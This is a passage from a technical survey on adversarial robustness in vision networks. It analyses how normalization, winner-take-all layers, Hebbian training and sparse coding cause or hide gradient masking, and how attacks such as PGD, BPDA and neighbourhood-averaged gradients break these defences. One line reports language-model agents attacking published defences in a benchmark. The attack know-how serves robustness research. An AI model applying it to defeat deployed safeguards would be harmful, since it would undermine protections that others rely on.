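The small constant ε in the denominator also limits how much the layer can magnify a change. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes ε in the calculation and finds that the derivative's size is at most 1/√ε, or about 316 at the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. When the activations are nearly equal, their standard deviation is small, so layer normalization magnifies tiny differences between them. This is a real increase in sensitivity because the outputs themselves move farther.

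### Dividing the two-input score

Take the earlier score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and divide it by 1 + ‖x‖. At (2, 1), s is 5 and the divisor is 3.24, so the new score is 1.55. Its gradient is

(3, 4)/3.24 − 5 · (2, 1)/(2.24 · 3.24²) ≈ (0.50, 1.02)

Normalization shortens the gradient from 5 to 1.14 and turns it by about 11 degrees. The score divided by the gradient's length is a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, and it is exact for a linear score. This estimate rises from 1 to 1.36. But the true distance is still 1, because the normalizing divisor is always positive and so the new score is zero exactly where s is zero.

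Turning the gradient weakens an attack very little here. A straight move against the turned gradient reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.02 instead of 1. Both entries of the gradient are still positive, so FGSM takes the same step as before.

The attacker can also remove the error by treating the divisor as a constant when taking the derivative. The gradient becomes (3, 4)/3.24, which points in the right direction, and the first-order estimate returns to 1. *Transforming Rank* (2026) applies the same change to RMSNorm to separate the effects of rescaling and projection. The outputs are the same with either derivative, so two programs can have the same decision boundary but different input gradients.

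The convolutional version of *ConwayNet*, the lateral-inhibition network, normalizes each image in the first layer and holds the image's statistics fixed in the backward pass. Differentiating through these statistics changed the sizes of the values in its gradient maps by a median of 48% to 75%, but barely changed which pixels ranked highest.

### A threshold after the division

The boundary can move when another layer, with its own weights and biases, follows the division. Suppose the classifier predicts the positive class when s/(1 + ‖x‖) ≥ 1. This is equivalent to s ≥ 1 + ‖x‖, so a fixed threshold after the division becomes a threshold on s that rises with the input's norm, which makes the boundary curved.

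| Score | Value at (2, 1) | Gradient length | First-order distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| s/(1 + ‖x‖) | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1 |
| s/(1 + ‖x‖) + 1 | 2.55 | 1.14 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| s/(1 + ‖x‖) − 1 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The last three rows have the same gradient but different boundary distances. Adding 1 moves the nearest boundary point to (1, 0), which is √2 away. Subtracting 1 brings the boundary to less than half its original distance. As with the plain shift in the first section, moving the boundary away from one class tends to bring it closer to the other, and its final position depends on training. Normalization can therefore make a network more or less robust, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

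### Batch normalization and robust accuracy

Batch normalization mostly lowers measured robustness. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without it and compared their accuracy under random noise and under PGD. They used images of house numbers, CIFAR-10's small photographs and ImageNet's larger ones. The max-norm limit was 0.01 for ImageNet and 0.03 for the others, on images scaled to unit variance. Each table cell gives accuracy without batch normalization, then with it.

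| Data and network | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 8-layer VGG | 83.6%, 78.1% | 27.1%, 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 79%, 73% | 52.9%, 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 69%, 58% | 20.3%, 14.9% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG (correct class in top five) | 60.67%, 65.36% | 32.81%, 21.96% |

VGG is a family of plain convolutional networks. The wide residual network needed a special initialization to train without batch normalization, so its comparison changes both the initialization and the normalization. With batch normalization, the other networks gained one or two points of accuracy on unmodified images but lost 11 to 17 points under PGD. Using the higher learning rate that batch normalization makes possible did not recover the lost accuracy.

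Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) found the same with layer normalization and two related methods in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They tested four kinds of normalization in seven combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy was lower than without normalization in all 28 cases. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, robust accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean limit of 0.25 was 28.00% without normalization, 19.50% with batch normalization and 17.38% with layer normalization.

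Gradient masking in the normalized networks can't explain these losses, because masking makes an attack find fewer adversarial examples. Masking in the networks without normalization could explain them, because it would make those networks look more robust than they are. Galloway and colleagues described their tests as unsuitable for a formal security evaluation, though results from attacks transferred from other networks agreed with their PGD results on ImageNet.

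One comparison in Benz and colleagues' results suggests some gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, a 50-layer residual network had 29.24% accuracy under PGD without normalization and 9.15% with batch normalization. Under an attack of the Carlini and Wagner type, which uses logit differences, the figures were 17.09% and 8.72%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. At a max-norm limit of 1/255, the two attacks gave nearly identical figures and the gap stayed at about 13 points. Batch normalization therefore still reduced robustness, but by less than the 20-point gap suggested.

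Galloway and colleagues argue that the harm arises because standardizing each unit discards information about how strongly it responded, which the network needs to distinguish clear cases from ambiguous ones. Benz and colleagues argue that normalization helps networks learn features that predict the label well but reverse under tiny changes. They also found that the input gradient stays less similar in normalized networks when noise shifts the image slightly.

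Amplification is a simpler contributor. Batch normalization divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a learned gain, so it amplifies changes wherever the gain exceeds the standard deviation. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that this can cancel the benefit of limiting amplification in the convolutional layers. Removing batch normalization made its networks more robust but less accurate on ordinary test images. According to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), the possible amplification grows exponentially with depth.

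These results complicate any comparison that uses batch normalization as the baseline. *Investigating the Role of Biological Constraints in Adversarial Robustness* (Le Thi Nguyet, 2021), a master's thesis at MIT, reports that "neural normalization", based on divisive normalization and lateral inhibition, performs better under attack than batch normalization. Some of that advantage may come from leaving batch normalization out. Testing a third network with no normalization would show how much.

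### The Hebbian network

*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* makes a stronger case for divisive normalization because it tests the parts of its design separately. Its network is a 16-layer VGG for CIFAR-10 with the first six blocks replaced. Each new block applies a convolution with filters scaled to unit length, then a ReLU, divisive normalization and a threshold.

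The divisor at each image location combines M, the mean activation of all the filters there, with M_max, the highest such mean anywhere in the image:

z = y / (0.1 · M_max + 0.9 · M)

Including M_max keeps the layer from amplifying weak activity at locations that contain mostly noise. Every term is proportional to the block's input, so the block is scale-invariant and its gradient has no component in the direction of that input.

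The threshold then keeps the largest 20% of each filter's activations in the image and sets the rest to zero. Training adds a Hebbian term that, at each location, rewards a high average activation among the top 10% of filters and penalizes activity in the others. The training data contained no noise or adversarial examples.

The attack columns below give accuracy under AutoAttack, with a max-norm limit of 2/255 or a Euclidean limit of 0.25. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

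| Network | Unmodified | Noise | Max norm | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Full design | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| No Hebbian term | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Batch instead of divisive normalization | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| No threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The full design doubles robust accuracy but lowers accuracy on unmodified images by about five points. Replacing divisive normalization with batch normalization removes most of the gain. However, the network with divisive normalization does worse than the standard one if it lacks either the Hebbian term or the threshold, so division is at most one of several causes of the improvement.

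The threshold makes the result hard to interpret. It is the only discontinuous step in the block, and removing it lowers robust accuracy more than any other change. An activation just below the cut-off outputs zero and has a derivative of zero, so the gradient does not reflect that a slight increase would switch it on at nearly full strength. About 80% of the activations have zero output and zero derivative. If this makes the attack less effective, we would expect the observed drop in robust accuracy when the threshold is removed.

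The network without the Hebbian term suggests the opposite. It kept only 8.8% despite having the same division and threshold, so a discontinuous layer wasn't enough to defeat AutoAttack. The Hebbian term acts only during training, and it may have raised the strong activations so far above the cut-off that small changes rarely push them below it, which would be a real increase in the distance to the decision boundary.

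The paper concludes that gradient masking isn't responsible, because attacks without gradients found nothing more. This is useful evidence, but such attacks can also fail because a random search rarely finds the few changes that work within a limit as tight as 2/255. The paper also reports larger minimum distances to a misclassification, but the attack used to measure them follows gradients through the same thresholds.

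Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Testing the Hebbian network properly requires an attack that uses the real threshold in the forward pass and a smooth substitute for its derivative in the backward pass, but the paper reports no such attack. The 21.5% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value could be close to it or well below it.

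### NormOut

Singh (2023), in *Synaptic Failure is a Flat Minima Optimizer*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, describes a much clearer case of masking. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, usually with the same probability for each. Singh's version, NormOut, imitates the tendency of weaker synapses to fail more often. It keeps each activation with probability

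p = activation / largest activation

so a unit at half the maximum survives half the time. The maximum can cover one unit across a batch of images, all the units in a layer for one image, or both together. Singh used NormOut in two late layers of a 16-layer VGG network and switched it off for testing, as is usual with dropout. The networks under attack were therefore ordinary deterministic ones.

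Singh attacked them on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and a max-norm limit of 8/255. Targeted PGD pushes each image towards a particular wrong class, while ordinary PGD can push it into any wrong class.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Targeted PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 13.2% | 4.8% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary dropout | 8.98% | 3.5% | 11% | 0% |
| NormOut, maximum over the batch | 30.9% | 7.4% | 12.3% | 0% |
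| NormOut, maximum over the layer | 56.3% | 36.3% | 14.2% | 0% |
| NormOut, maximum over both | 89.1% | 84.8% | 16.2% | 0% |

The last network classified 91.1% of unmodified images correctly, so FGSM barely affected it. Ordinary PGD should succeed at least as often as targeted PGD, because an image pushed into a chosen wrong class is also misclassified. But accuracy was 84.8% under ordinary PGD and only 16.2% under targeted PGD. Square, which uses no gradients, reduced every network in the table to 0%, so there is no sign that NormOut moved the decision boundary a useful distance from the images.

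Singh recognized the masking but could not identify its cause. With the layer switched off, the network had no randomness or discontinuous step that could explain it. Singh also rejected a flat loss surface as the cause, because the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of curvature, was 175.4 for this network and 31.8 for the one without dropout. The thesis suggests that the loss surface is too sharply curved for an attack to follow, or that the loss no longer tracked accuracy.

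Very large logits would explain the pattern more simply. The network's test loss ended higher than it started, even though 91.1% of its answers were correct. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. If the test loss started near that value and nearly all the final loss came from the 8.9% of answers that were wrong, those answers had an average loss of about 26. That requires logit gaps of about 26, well beyond the 17 at which the cross-entropy gradient starts to round to zero.

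Large logits would also explain why the targeted attack worked. The targeted loss measures how improbable the chosen wrong class is, so its gradient with respect to the logits is close to its maximum when the network is almost certain of the correct class. The Fisher–Rao norm doesn't rule out this explanation, because it averages over images and concerns changes to the weights rather than the input. A few confident errors can make the norm large even when the input gradient is zero for nearly every correctly classified image. The thesis doesn't report logits or gradient sizes, but an attack that divides the logits by a constant would test the explanation.

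Whatever the cause, training with the normalizing layer NormOut changed the other layers' weights, and the gradient masking remained after the layer was removed at test time. Substituting a different derivative for NormOut would not help an attacker, because the tested network no longer contains it.

### Corruptions are a different test

Some of the evidence for normalization concerns corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, rather than adversarial attacks. Corruptions don't depend on the network being tested, while an attacker searches for the change that network handles worst.

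In the Hebbian network's two tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 3,072 values, which gives it a total length of about 5.5, more than twenty times the attack's Euclidean limit of 0.25. But the noise typically moves the input only 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance, while an attack can move the input the full 0.25 in the direction that leads to the boundary. The standard network did worse under the attack (13.9%) than under the noise (26.6%).

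Gains in accuracy under noise and under adversarial attack don't always go together. Without its threshold, the Hebbian network was more accurate than the standard network under noise (37.5% versus 26.6%) but less accurate under the max-norm attack (3.7% versus 10.4%). In Galloway and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, batch normalization raised the 16-layer network's accuracy under noise and lowered it under PGD. Results also differ between types of corruption. Benz and colleagues found that normalized networks did worse on noise and better on fog and low contrast.

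Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added divisive normalization to a network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. Their network kept 99% of a standard network's accuracy on unmodified images and had a relative gain of 18% on corrupted ones, which would, for example, raise 40% accuracy to about 47%. The comparison measures the combined effect of the visual-cortex stage and the normalization, and it does not show how close the decision boundary is in the worst direction.

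ConwayNet's convolutional network averaged 91.7% accuracy under noise, versus 76.4% for the same network without lateral inhibition. But mixing a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output, with no inhibition, gave between 87.2% and 90.9%. Most of the benefit can therefore come from smoothing. Blurring averages out fine-grained random noise, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can choose smoother changes that survive it.

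## Thresholds and winner-take-all layers

A hard threshold, like the one in the Hebbian network, makes a unit's output jump when its activation crosses the cut-off. A ReLU's output doesn't jump, because its cut-off is zero and its output grows gradually from there. In a winner-take-all layer, competition between units sets the cut-off, and the layer passes on only the largest activation or the k largest.

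### A small example

Suppose a layer has two activations, 1.00 and 0.99, and keeps only the larger one. The next layer computes a score by multiplying the first activation by 2 and the second by −3 and adding the results. A positive score means the positive class. The first layer keeps the 1.00, so the score is 2.00. If the second activation rises by 0.02, to 1.01, the layer keeps that one and the score becomes −3.03.

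Before the change, the gradient of the score with respect to the two activations was (2, 0). The second component is zero because small changes to the second activation have no effect on the score until that activation reaches 1.00. The first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is therefore 2/2, or 1. The true distance is about 0.007, because lowering the first activation by 0.005 and raising the second by 0.005 produces a tie. The estimate is about 140 times too large, and the gradient gives no indication that the input is close to the boundary.

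An attack that followed this gradient would succeed, but only by luck. Lowering the first activation by 0.02 lets the second unit win, and the score falls to −2.97. If the second unit's weight were 5 instead of −3, the gradient would still be (2, 0), but the same step would raise the score to 4.95. The gradient doesn't depend on the losing unit's weight, so an attacker can't use it to tell whether a jump will help.

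In general, when unit j replaces unit i among the winners, the input to the next layer jumps by

(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) · x*

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two units' outgoing weights and x* is the activation they share at the moment of the swap. In the example this is (−3 − 2) · 1, or −5. Since x* is the k-th largest activation, keeping fewer units makes the jumps larger. If the activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, x* is about 0.84 when the layer keeps 20% of its units and 1.28 when it keeps 10%. When it keeps half, x* is about zero and the layer behaves much like a ReLU.

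### The k-WTA defence

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) used these jumps as a defence. It replaced every ReLU in standard image classifiers with a k-WTA layer and set k to a fixed fraction γ of the layer's units. In a convolutional network, the units from all filters and image locations in a layer compete in a single pool.

Xiao and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples would still exist, and wanted them to be "evasive rather than eliminated". Attackers could still approximate the gradients that earlier defences hid, so Xiao and colleagues tried to make the gradient undefined. But it is undefined only where the network's output jumps. Between jumps the network is linear, and the software returns the correct gradient for the current linear piece. The defence works only if the pieces are too small for that gradient to be useful.

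They tested an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a max norm of 0.031, about 8/255. The k-WTA layers kept 10% of their units. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on unmodified images.

| Training | Activation | Unmodified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
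| Standard | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6% | 55.0% |

The pattern was similar on images of house numbers, where k-WTA raised the adversarially trained network's figure from 42.7% to 56.9%. Keeping much less than 10% of the units lowered both kinds of accuracy.

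### The dense-discontinuity theorem

Xiao and colleagues proved that jumps are dense in a wide enough layer. Their theorem concerns a single layer with m inputs and l units, random normally distributed weights, no biases, and γ below 0.48. Scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change which units win, so the theorem measures only sideways movement. It writes a second input as x′ = c(x + Δx), where Δx is perpendicular to x. If

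l ≥ C · (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

for a large enough constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every x′ with ‖Δx‖²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. In other words, sideways movement in any direction soon crosses a jump. Because β is a squared distance, halving the distance requires a layer about four times as wide.

The proof starts with two inputs, x and x′, at a fixed angle. Each unit's response to x′ is a mixture of its response to x and an independent random amount. A wide layer has many units just above the cut-off and many just below it, so one of the lower units almost certainly overtakes one of the higher ones. Xiao and colleagues extend this to all inputs at that angle by covering them with a finite grid. The result also holds for larger angles because the inputs that share a set of winners form a convex region.

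The theorem does not show that k-WTA makes a network robust. It establishes that the winners change, but not whether the prediction does, and frequent jumps could just as easily bring the decision boundary closer. It also assumes untrained weights and requires an enormous layer. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, m is 3,072. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the photograph by about 6% of its typical Euclidean length, so β is about 0.0035. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires more than 100 million units even if C is 1, whereas the first layer of the tested network has about 65,000. Trained k-WTA networks do have dense jumps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them at that size.

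### Why training still works

A second theorem explains why the jumps need not disrupt training, even though training also follows gradients, with respect to the weights instead of the input. If no two training inputs point in the same direction, a sufficiently wide random layer gives each input a set of winners that shares no unit with any other input's. Adjusting the outgoing weight of one winner per input is then enough to fit each label separately.

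In real networks, the sets of winners overlap to some extent, but a weight update changes the winners for only a few training examples. The loss is a sum over all the examples, so each jump has little effect on it. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the training loss against changes in the weights, it was largely smooth. However, training became slow when the layers kept 20% of their units or fewer. For standard training, they therefore started at 20% and lowered the share by half a percentage point every two passes through the data until it reached 10%.

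### The case against a smooth substitute

Xiao and colleagues expected attackers to try BPDA, which runs the real layer forward and uses a smooth stand-in to compute gradients. They knew of no smooth function that approximated a k-WTA network. They argued that even if someone found a stand-in for a single layer, an attacker would need it at every layer, and the errors would accumulate until the gradient was useless.

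This argument assumes that the attacker has to approximate the network closely, but an attack only needs a direction in which the loss tends to rise over the allowed distance. The loss can jump at every small step and still have a clear overall trend, which an attacker can find by averaging over nearby inputs.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks that kept 10% of their units, limiting perturbations to a max norm of 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

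They then moved an image in a random direction, by at most 0.1% of the input, and plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there for a while, and jumped again. A gradient describes the slope of one of these plateaus but doesn't measure the drop at its edge.

Their final attack averaged over a neighbourhood. At each of 100 steps it used 20,000 noisy copies of the image, in pairs x + δ and x − δ, with a noise standard deviation of 8/255. This takes two million evaluations per image, but it averages out the local jumps and leaves the trend. The standard network's accuracy fell from the published 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained network's fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. (The 50.0% is the figure that Tramèr and colleagues quote for the original result, which the table above gives as 50.7%.)

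There are two ways to do this averaging, and the paper is ambiguous about which one it used. The text proposes finite differences, which compare the loss at different points, while the printed formula averages ordinary backpropagated gradients. A standard finite-difference estimate is the average of

[L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ / (2σ²)

where L is the loss and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a smooth function, both methods approach the same answer as the number of copies grows. For a function with jumps, they don't.

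In the two-unit example, if the first activation stays at 1.00 and the second gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second unit wins about 46% of the time. The slope is −3 whenever it wins, so the average gradient is about −1.4. The slope of the averaged score is about −21, and nearly all of that comes from the jump. Finite differences include the jump because they compare values on either side of it, but averaged gradients leave it out. Here the averaged gradients still point in the right direction, while the gradient at the original point is zero.

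### What the original tests missed

Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing gradient attacks on a k-WTA network with adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy. The gradient attacks worked better, whereas masked networks often show the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. They thought the biggest gap was the lack of attacks that query the model directly. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) included k-WTA in a study of attacks that work without the network's weights. The original gradient attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps and did not restart from several random points.

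*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) lists the comparison with transfer attacks as one of five common checks for masking. The other four are that multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, larger perturbation limits should lower accuracy, unlimited attacks should nearly always succeed, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples. Some earlier studies of spiking networks, whose neurons fire when they reach a hard threshold, had relied on these checks alone. The k-WTA network passed the transfer check despite having almost no real robustness, so passing such a check is weak evidence of robustness.

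This kind of failure was also hard to diagnose automatically at first. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language-model agents to attack 51 published implementations of defences. The best agent got usable gradient code in 22 cases, but halved the model's accuracy in only 11. When the gradients existed but did not help the attack, the agents never found the right fix. The agents used models from early 2025, and current models are far more capable.

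### Why adversarial training got worse

The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, while its k-WTA counterpart kept 0.16% under the averaged attack. These figures come from different attacks, but ordinary gradient attacks are usually close to the best available on adversarially trained ReLU networks, as they were on the one by Mądry and colleagues. The k-WTA layer therefore seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

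Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

minimize over the weights: the average of max L(x + δ), with δ within the limit

The inner problem in adversarial training is to find the most damaging change to each image, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this change does less damage. Xiao and colleagues used eight steps of PGD for the inner problem. In a ReLU network, this usually finds a change close to the worst one. In a k-WTA network, the gradient is valid only on the current plateau, so PGD tends to return a change that does much less damage. The network learns to resist these weak examples, but little in the training objective pushes the decision boundary away from stronger ones. The objective may even reward a more jagged loss, because that also makes the inner attack fail.

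Training against the averaged attack is an obvious remedy, but it would take 160,000 evaluations per image in each pass through the data instead of eight, because each of the eight steps uses 20,000 copies.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps may also do direct harm, because fluctuating logits could create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be correct and confident. Their experiments don't show how much of the lost robustness comes from these extra weak points and how much from poor training examples. They found that several other defences also made models less robust when added to adversarial training.

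### Softer competition

Letting the losing units stay partly active can remove the jumps while keeping the competition between units. Some recent evidence favours gradual switching. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks whose activation functions differ in how sharply they bend. Robust accuracy rises until the largest second derivative is between about 4 and 10, then declines. This holds across several training methods and two sets of photographs. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula log(1 + eᵃᶻ)/a, the largest second derivative is a/4, so the best values of a would be between about 16 and 40. A jump is sharper than any such curve, but the experiments used units that act independently, so applying the result to winner-take-all layers is an extrapolation.

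Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, built a network around soft competition. Each hidden neuron computes uₖ, the cosine similarity between its weights and the input, and the layer turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1:

yₖ = b^(uₖ + w₀ₖ) / Σₗ b^(uₗ + w₀ₗ)

Here w₀ₖ is the neuron's bias and b sets how strongly the leading neuron dominates. As b goes to infinity, this becomes a hard winner-take-all layer. The main training runs used b = 1,000.

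In the two-unit example, with no biases, activations of 1.00 and 0.99 now give shares of about 0.517 and 0.483. With the same readout weights, the score is −0.41, and raising the second activation by 0.02 changes it to −0.59. The gradient predicts this change accurately, giving −0.172 against an actual −0.173. Rounding is also unlikely to erase the gradient in this layer, because cosine similarities differ by at most 2. That limits the lead inside the softmax to about 13.8 before biases are added, below the 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding becomes a problem.

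SoftHebb's hidden layer learns without labels. For each training image, the rule

Δwᵢₖ = η · yₖ · (xᵢ − uₖwᵢₖ)

moves each neuron's weights towards the image in proportion to the neuron's share, where η is the learning rate. A neuron's weights end up resembling the average of the images it responds to. An ordinary linear classifier, trained with labels, then reads the hidden layer's output.

With 2,000 hidden neurons, the SoftHebb network classified 97.80% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.65% for a network of the same size trained by backpropagation. Under PGD with 200 steps and five random restarts, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 50% at a max-norm limit of 16/255. SoftHebb's accuracy fell that far only at 64/255, where the ordinary network's was zero. SoftHebb was also more robust on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing.

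At the larger limits, the changes that fooled SoftHebb often turned one digit into another, so that a 4 looked like a 0. This is some evidence against masking, because a meaningless gradient is unlikely to produce a recognizable digit. It doesn't rule out smaller changes that PGD failed to find.

Moraitis and colleagues ran two control experiments to find the source of the robustness. In one, they trained a network by backpropagation with a softmax in its hidden layer. It was much less robust than SoftHebb, which suggests that the learned weights matter more than the softmax. It was also less accurate on unmodified digits, at 94.38%.

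The other control compared SoftHebb with two standard unsupervised methods: K-means, which groups similar images, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation. Each method had 100 units, and SoftHebb was again the most robust. However, K-means and PCA classified poorly with a softmax (53.64% and 28.55% accuracy), so both used ReLUs instead. The comparison therefore changed the activation function as well as the weights.

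The attacks are less convincing than the controls. The evaluation used only PGD, with no query or transfer attacks to check the result. The final classifier could also have produced logits large enough to weaken PGD, even though the hidden softmax was unlikely to saturate. The task may have suited the method too, since an average of similar handwritten digits still looks like a digit. On CIFAR-10, where an average of many photographs is mostly a blur, SoftHebb reached only 50.27% accuracy on unmodified images. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022) extends the method to several layers and uses PGD to find the images that most activate each neuron.

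Moraitis and colleagues also trained a hard winner-take-all version. It was nearly as accurate as the soft one on unmodified digits, but they compared the two only on accuracy and learning speed. Attacking both versions with finite differences would show how much robustness the soft competition itself adds.

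## Sparse coding with lateral inhibition

A k-WTA layer ranks units by activation, regardless of which patterns they respond to. In sparse coding, an active unit suppresses the others in proportion to how much their preferred patterns overlap with its own. If one unit already accounts for an edge in the image, a unit tuned to a slightly different angle stays inactive, even though the image would have activated it without the first unit's inhibition.

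### The objective and the algorithm

Sparse coding approximates an input x as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary. It chooses the weights, a, by solving

minimize over a: ½‖x − Da‖² + λ · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Each column of D is a dictionary element, scaled here to length 1, and Da is the reconstruction of the input. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer units active. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has values.

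The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, solves this problem with a network of competing neurons. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, write the equation for neuron k as

τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ≠ₖ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ

Here uₖ is the neuron's internal state, comparable to a membrane potential, and τ is a time constant. The drive bₖ = Dₖᵀx measures how well the input matches the neuron's dictionary element. The sum is the lateral inhibition, where Gₖₙ = DₖᵀDₙ is the overlap between elements k and n. The output aₖ is uₖ − λ when uₖ is above λ, and zero otherwise. This version allows only positive activations, while others also allow negative ones.

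For example, the dictionary elements D₁ = (1, 0) and D₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6. With a threshold of λ = 0.1 and an input of (1, 0), the drives are 1 and 0.6. Both units would be active in a ReLU layer with the same weights and threshold, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.5. In LCA, unit 1's output settles at 0.9, which inhibits unit 2 by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Unit 2's internal state is then 0.06, below the threshold, so its output is zero.

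### The gradient for a fixed active set

Let S be the set of active units and D_S the matrix of their dictionary elements. Once the network settles, du/dt is zero, and the equations for the active units become

D_Sᵀ(x − D_S a_S) = λ1

where 1 is a vector of ones. If the active elements are linearly independent, the solution is

a_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λ1)

As long as S stays the same, the only part that depends on the input is D_Sᵀx, so the derivative is

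∂a_S/∂x = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ

Every silent unit has a derivative of zero. In a ReLU layer, the derivative of the active units would be D_Sᵀ alone, so the inverse matrix comes from the inhibition.

That inverse can make gradients larger. For two active units with overlap g, the code can change by up to 1/√(1 − g) times as much as the input, which is 1.58 times when g is 0.6 and 10 times when g is 0.99. The reconstruction D_S a_S never changes by more than the input, because its derivative is a projection that removes any change perpendicular to the active elements and leaves the rest unchanged.

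### Where the gradient misleads

Suppose a classifier scores the two-unit code as a₁ − 3a₂ and predicts the positive class when the score is positive. At the input (1, 0), the score is 0.9. Only unit 1 is active, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.9. But once x₂ rises above 0.05, unit 2 becomes active and the gradient changes to (1, −4.5). The nearest boundary point is about (0.95, 0.24), at a distance of 0.24.

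An attack that follows the original gradient lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. This weakens unit 2's drive and the inhibition on it equally, so unit 2 stays silent, and the attack has to move the input by at least 0.9. A random start that raises x₂ above 0.05 gives the attacker the missing part of the gradient.

This failure is milder than the one in k-WTA. With the threshold used here, a newly active unit's output grows gradually from zero, so the code is continuous but has kinks. With enough samples, averaging ordinary gradients over nearby inputs therefore gives the same slope as finite differences. A hard-threshold version of LCA outputs uₖ instead of uₖ − λ, so a unit's output jumps by λ when it becomes active.

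The active-set formula is wrong for a network that stops the solver well before its activations settle. In the example, ten steps of 0.1τ from zero give activations of about 0.51 and 0.18, far from the settled values of 0.9 and 0. Unit 2 takes about five time constants to reach zero. For a network that stops this early, the attacker should backpropagate through the steps the network actually takes. A long loop does not necessarily make this gradient vanish, because the input enters the equation at every step.

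The attacker's solver also has to match the one in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) used 25 solver iterations during training but computed the exact code at deployment. *WARP-LCA* (2024) adds a network that predicts a good starting state, which reduces the number of iterations and avoids some of the poor solutions that LCA finds with hard thresholds. With hard thresholds, the starting state can affect the final code, so an attacker would have to include the predictor too.

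The largest errors come from leaving the solver out of backpropagation. If the software treats the whole code as a constant, the input gradient is zero. If it treats only the inhibition as a constant, each active unit's gradient is its own dictionary element. With both units active in the example, the score's gradient appears to be (−0.8, −2.4) instead of (1, −4.5). The first component has the wrong sign, so FGSM would raise x₁ when it should lower it. A front end that also rounds its code to a few levels needs a substitute derivative for the rounding.

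### Curved response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues argue geometrically that inhibition brings real robustness. They consider all the inputs that produce the same response in one neuron. For a neuron that applies a sigmoid or ReLU to a weighted sum, these inputs form a flat surface perpendicular to its weight vector. Moving along this surface can change the image greatly without changing the response.

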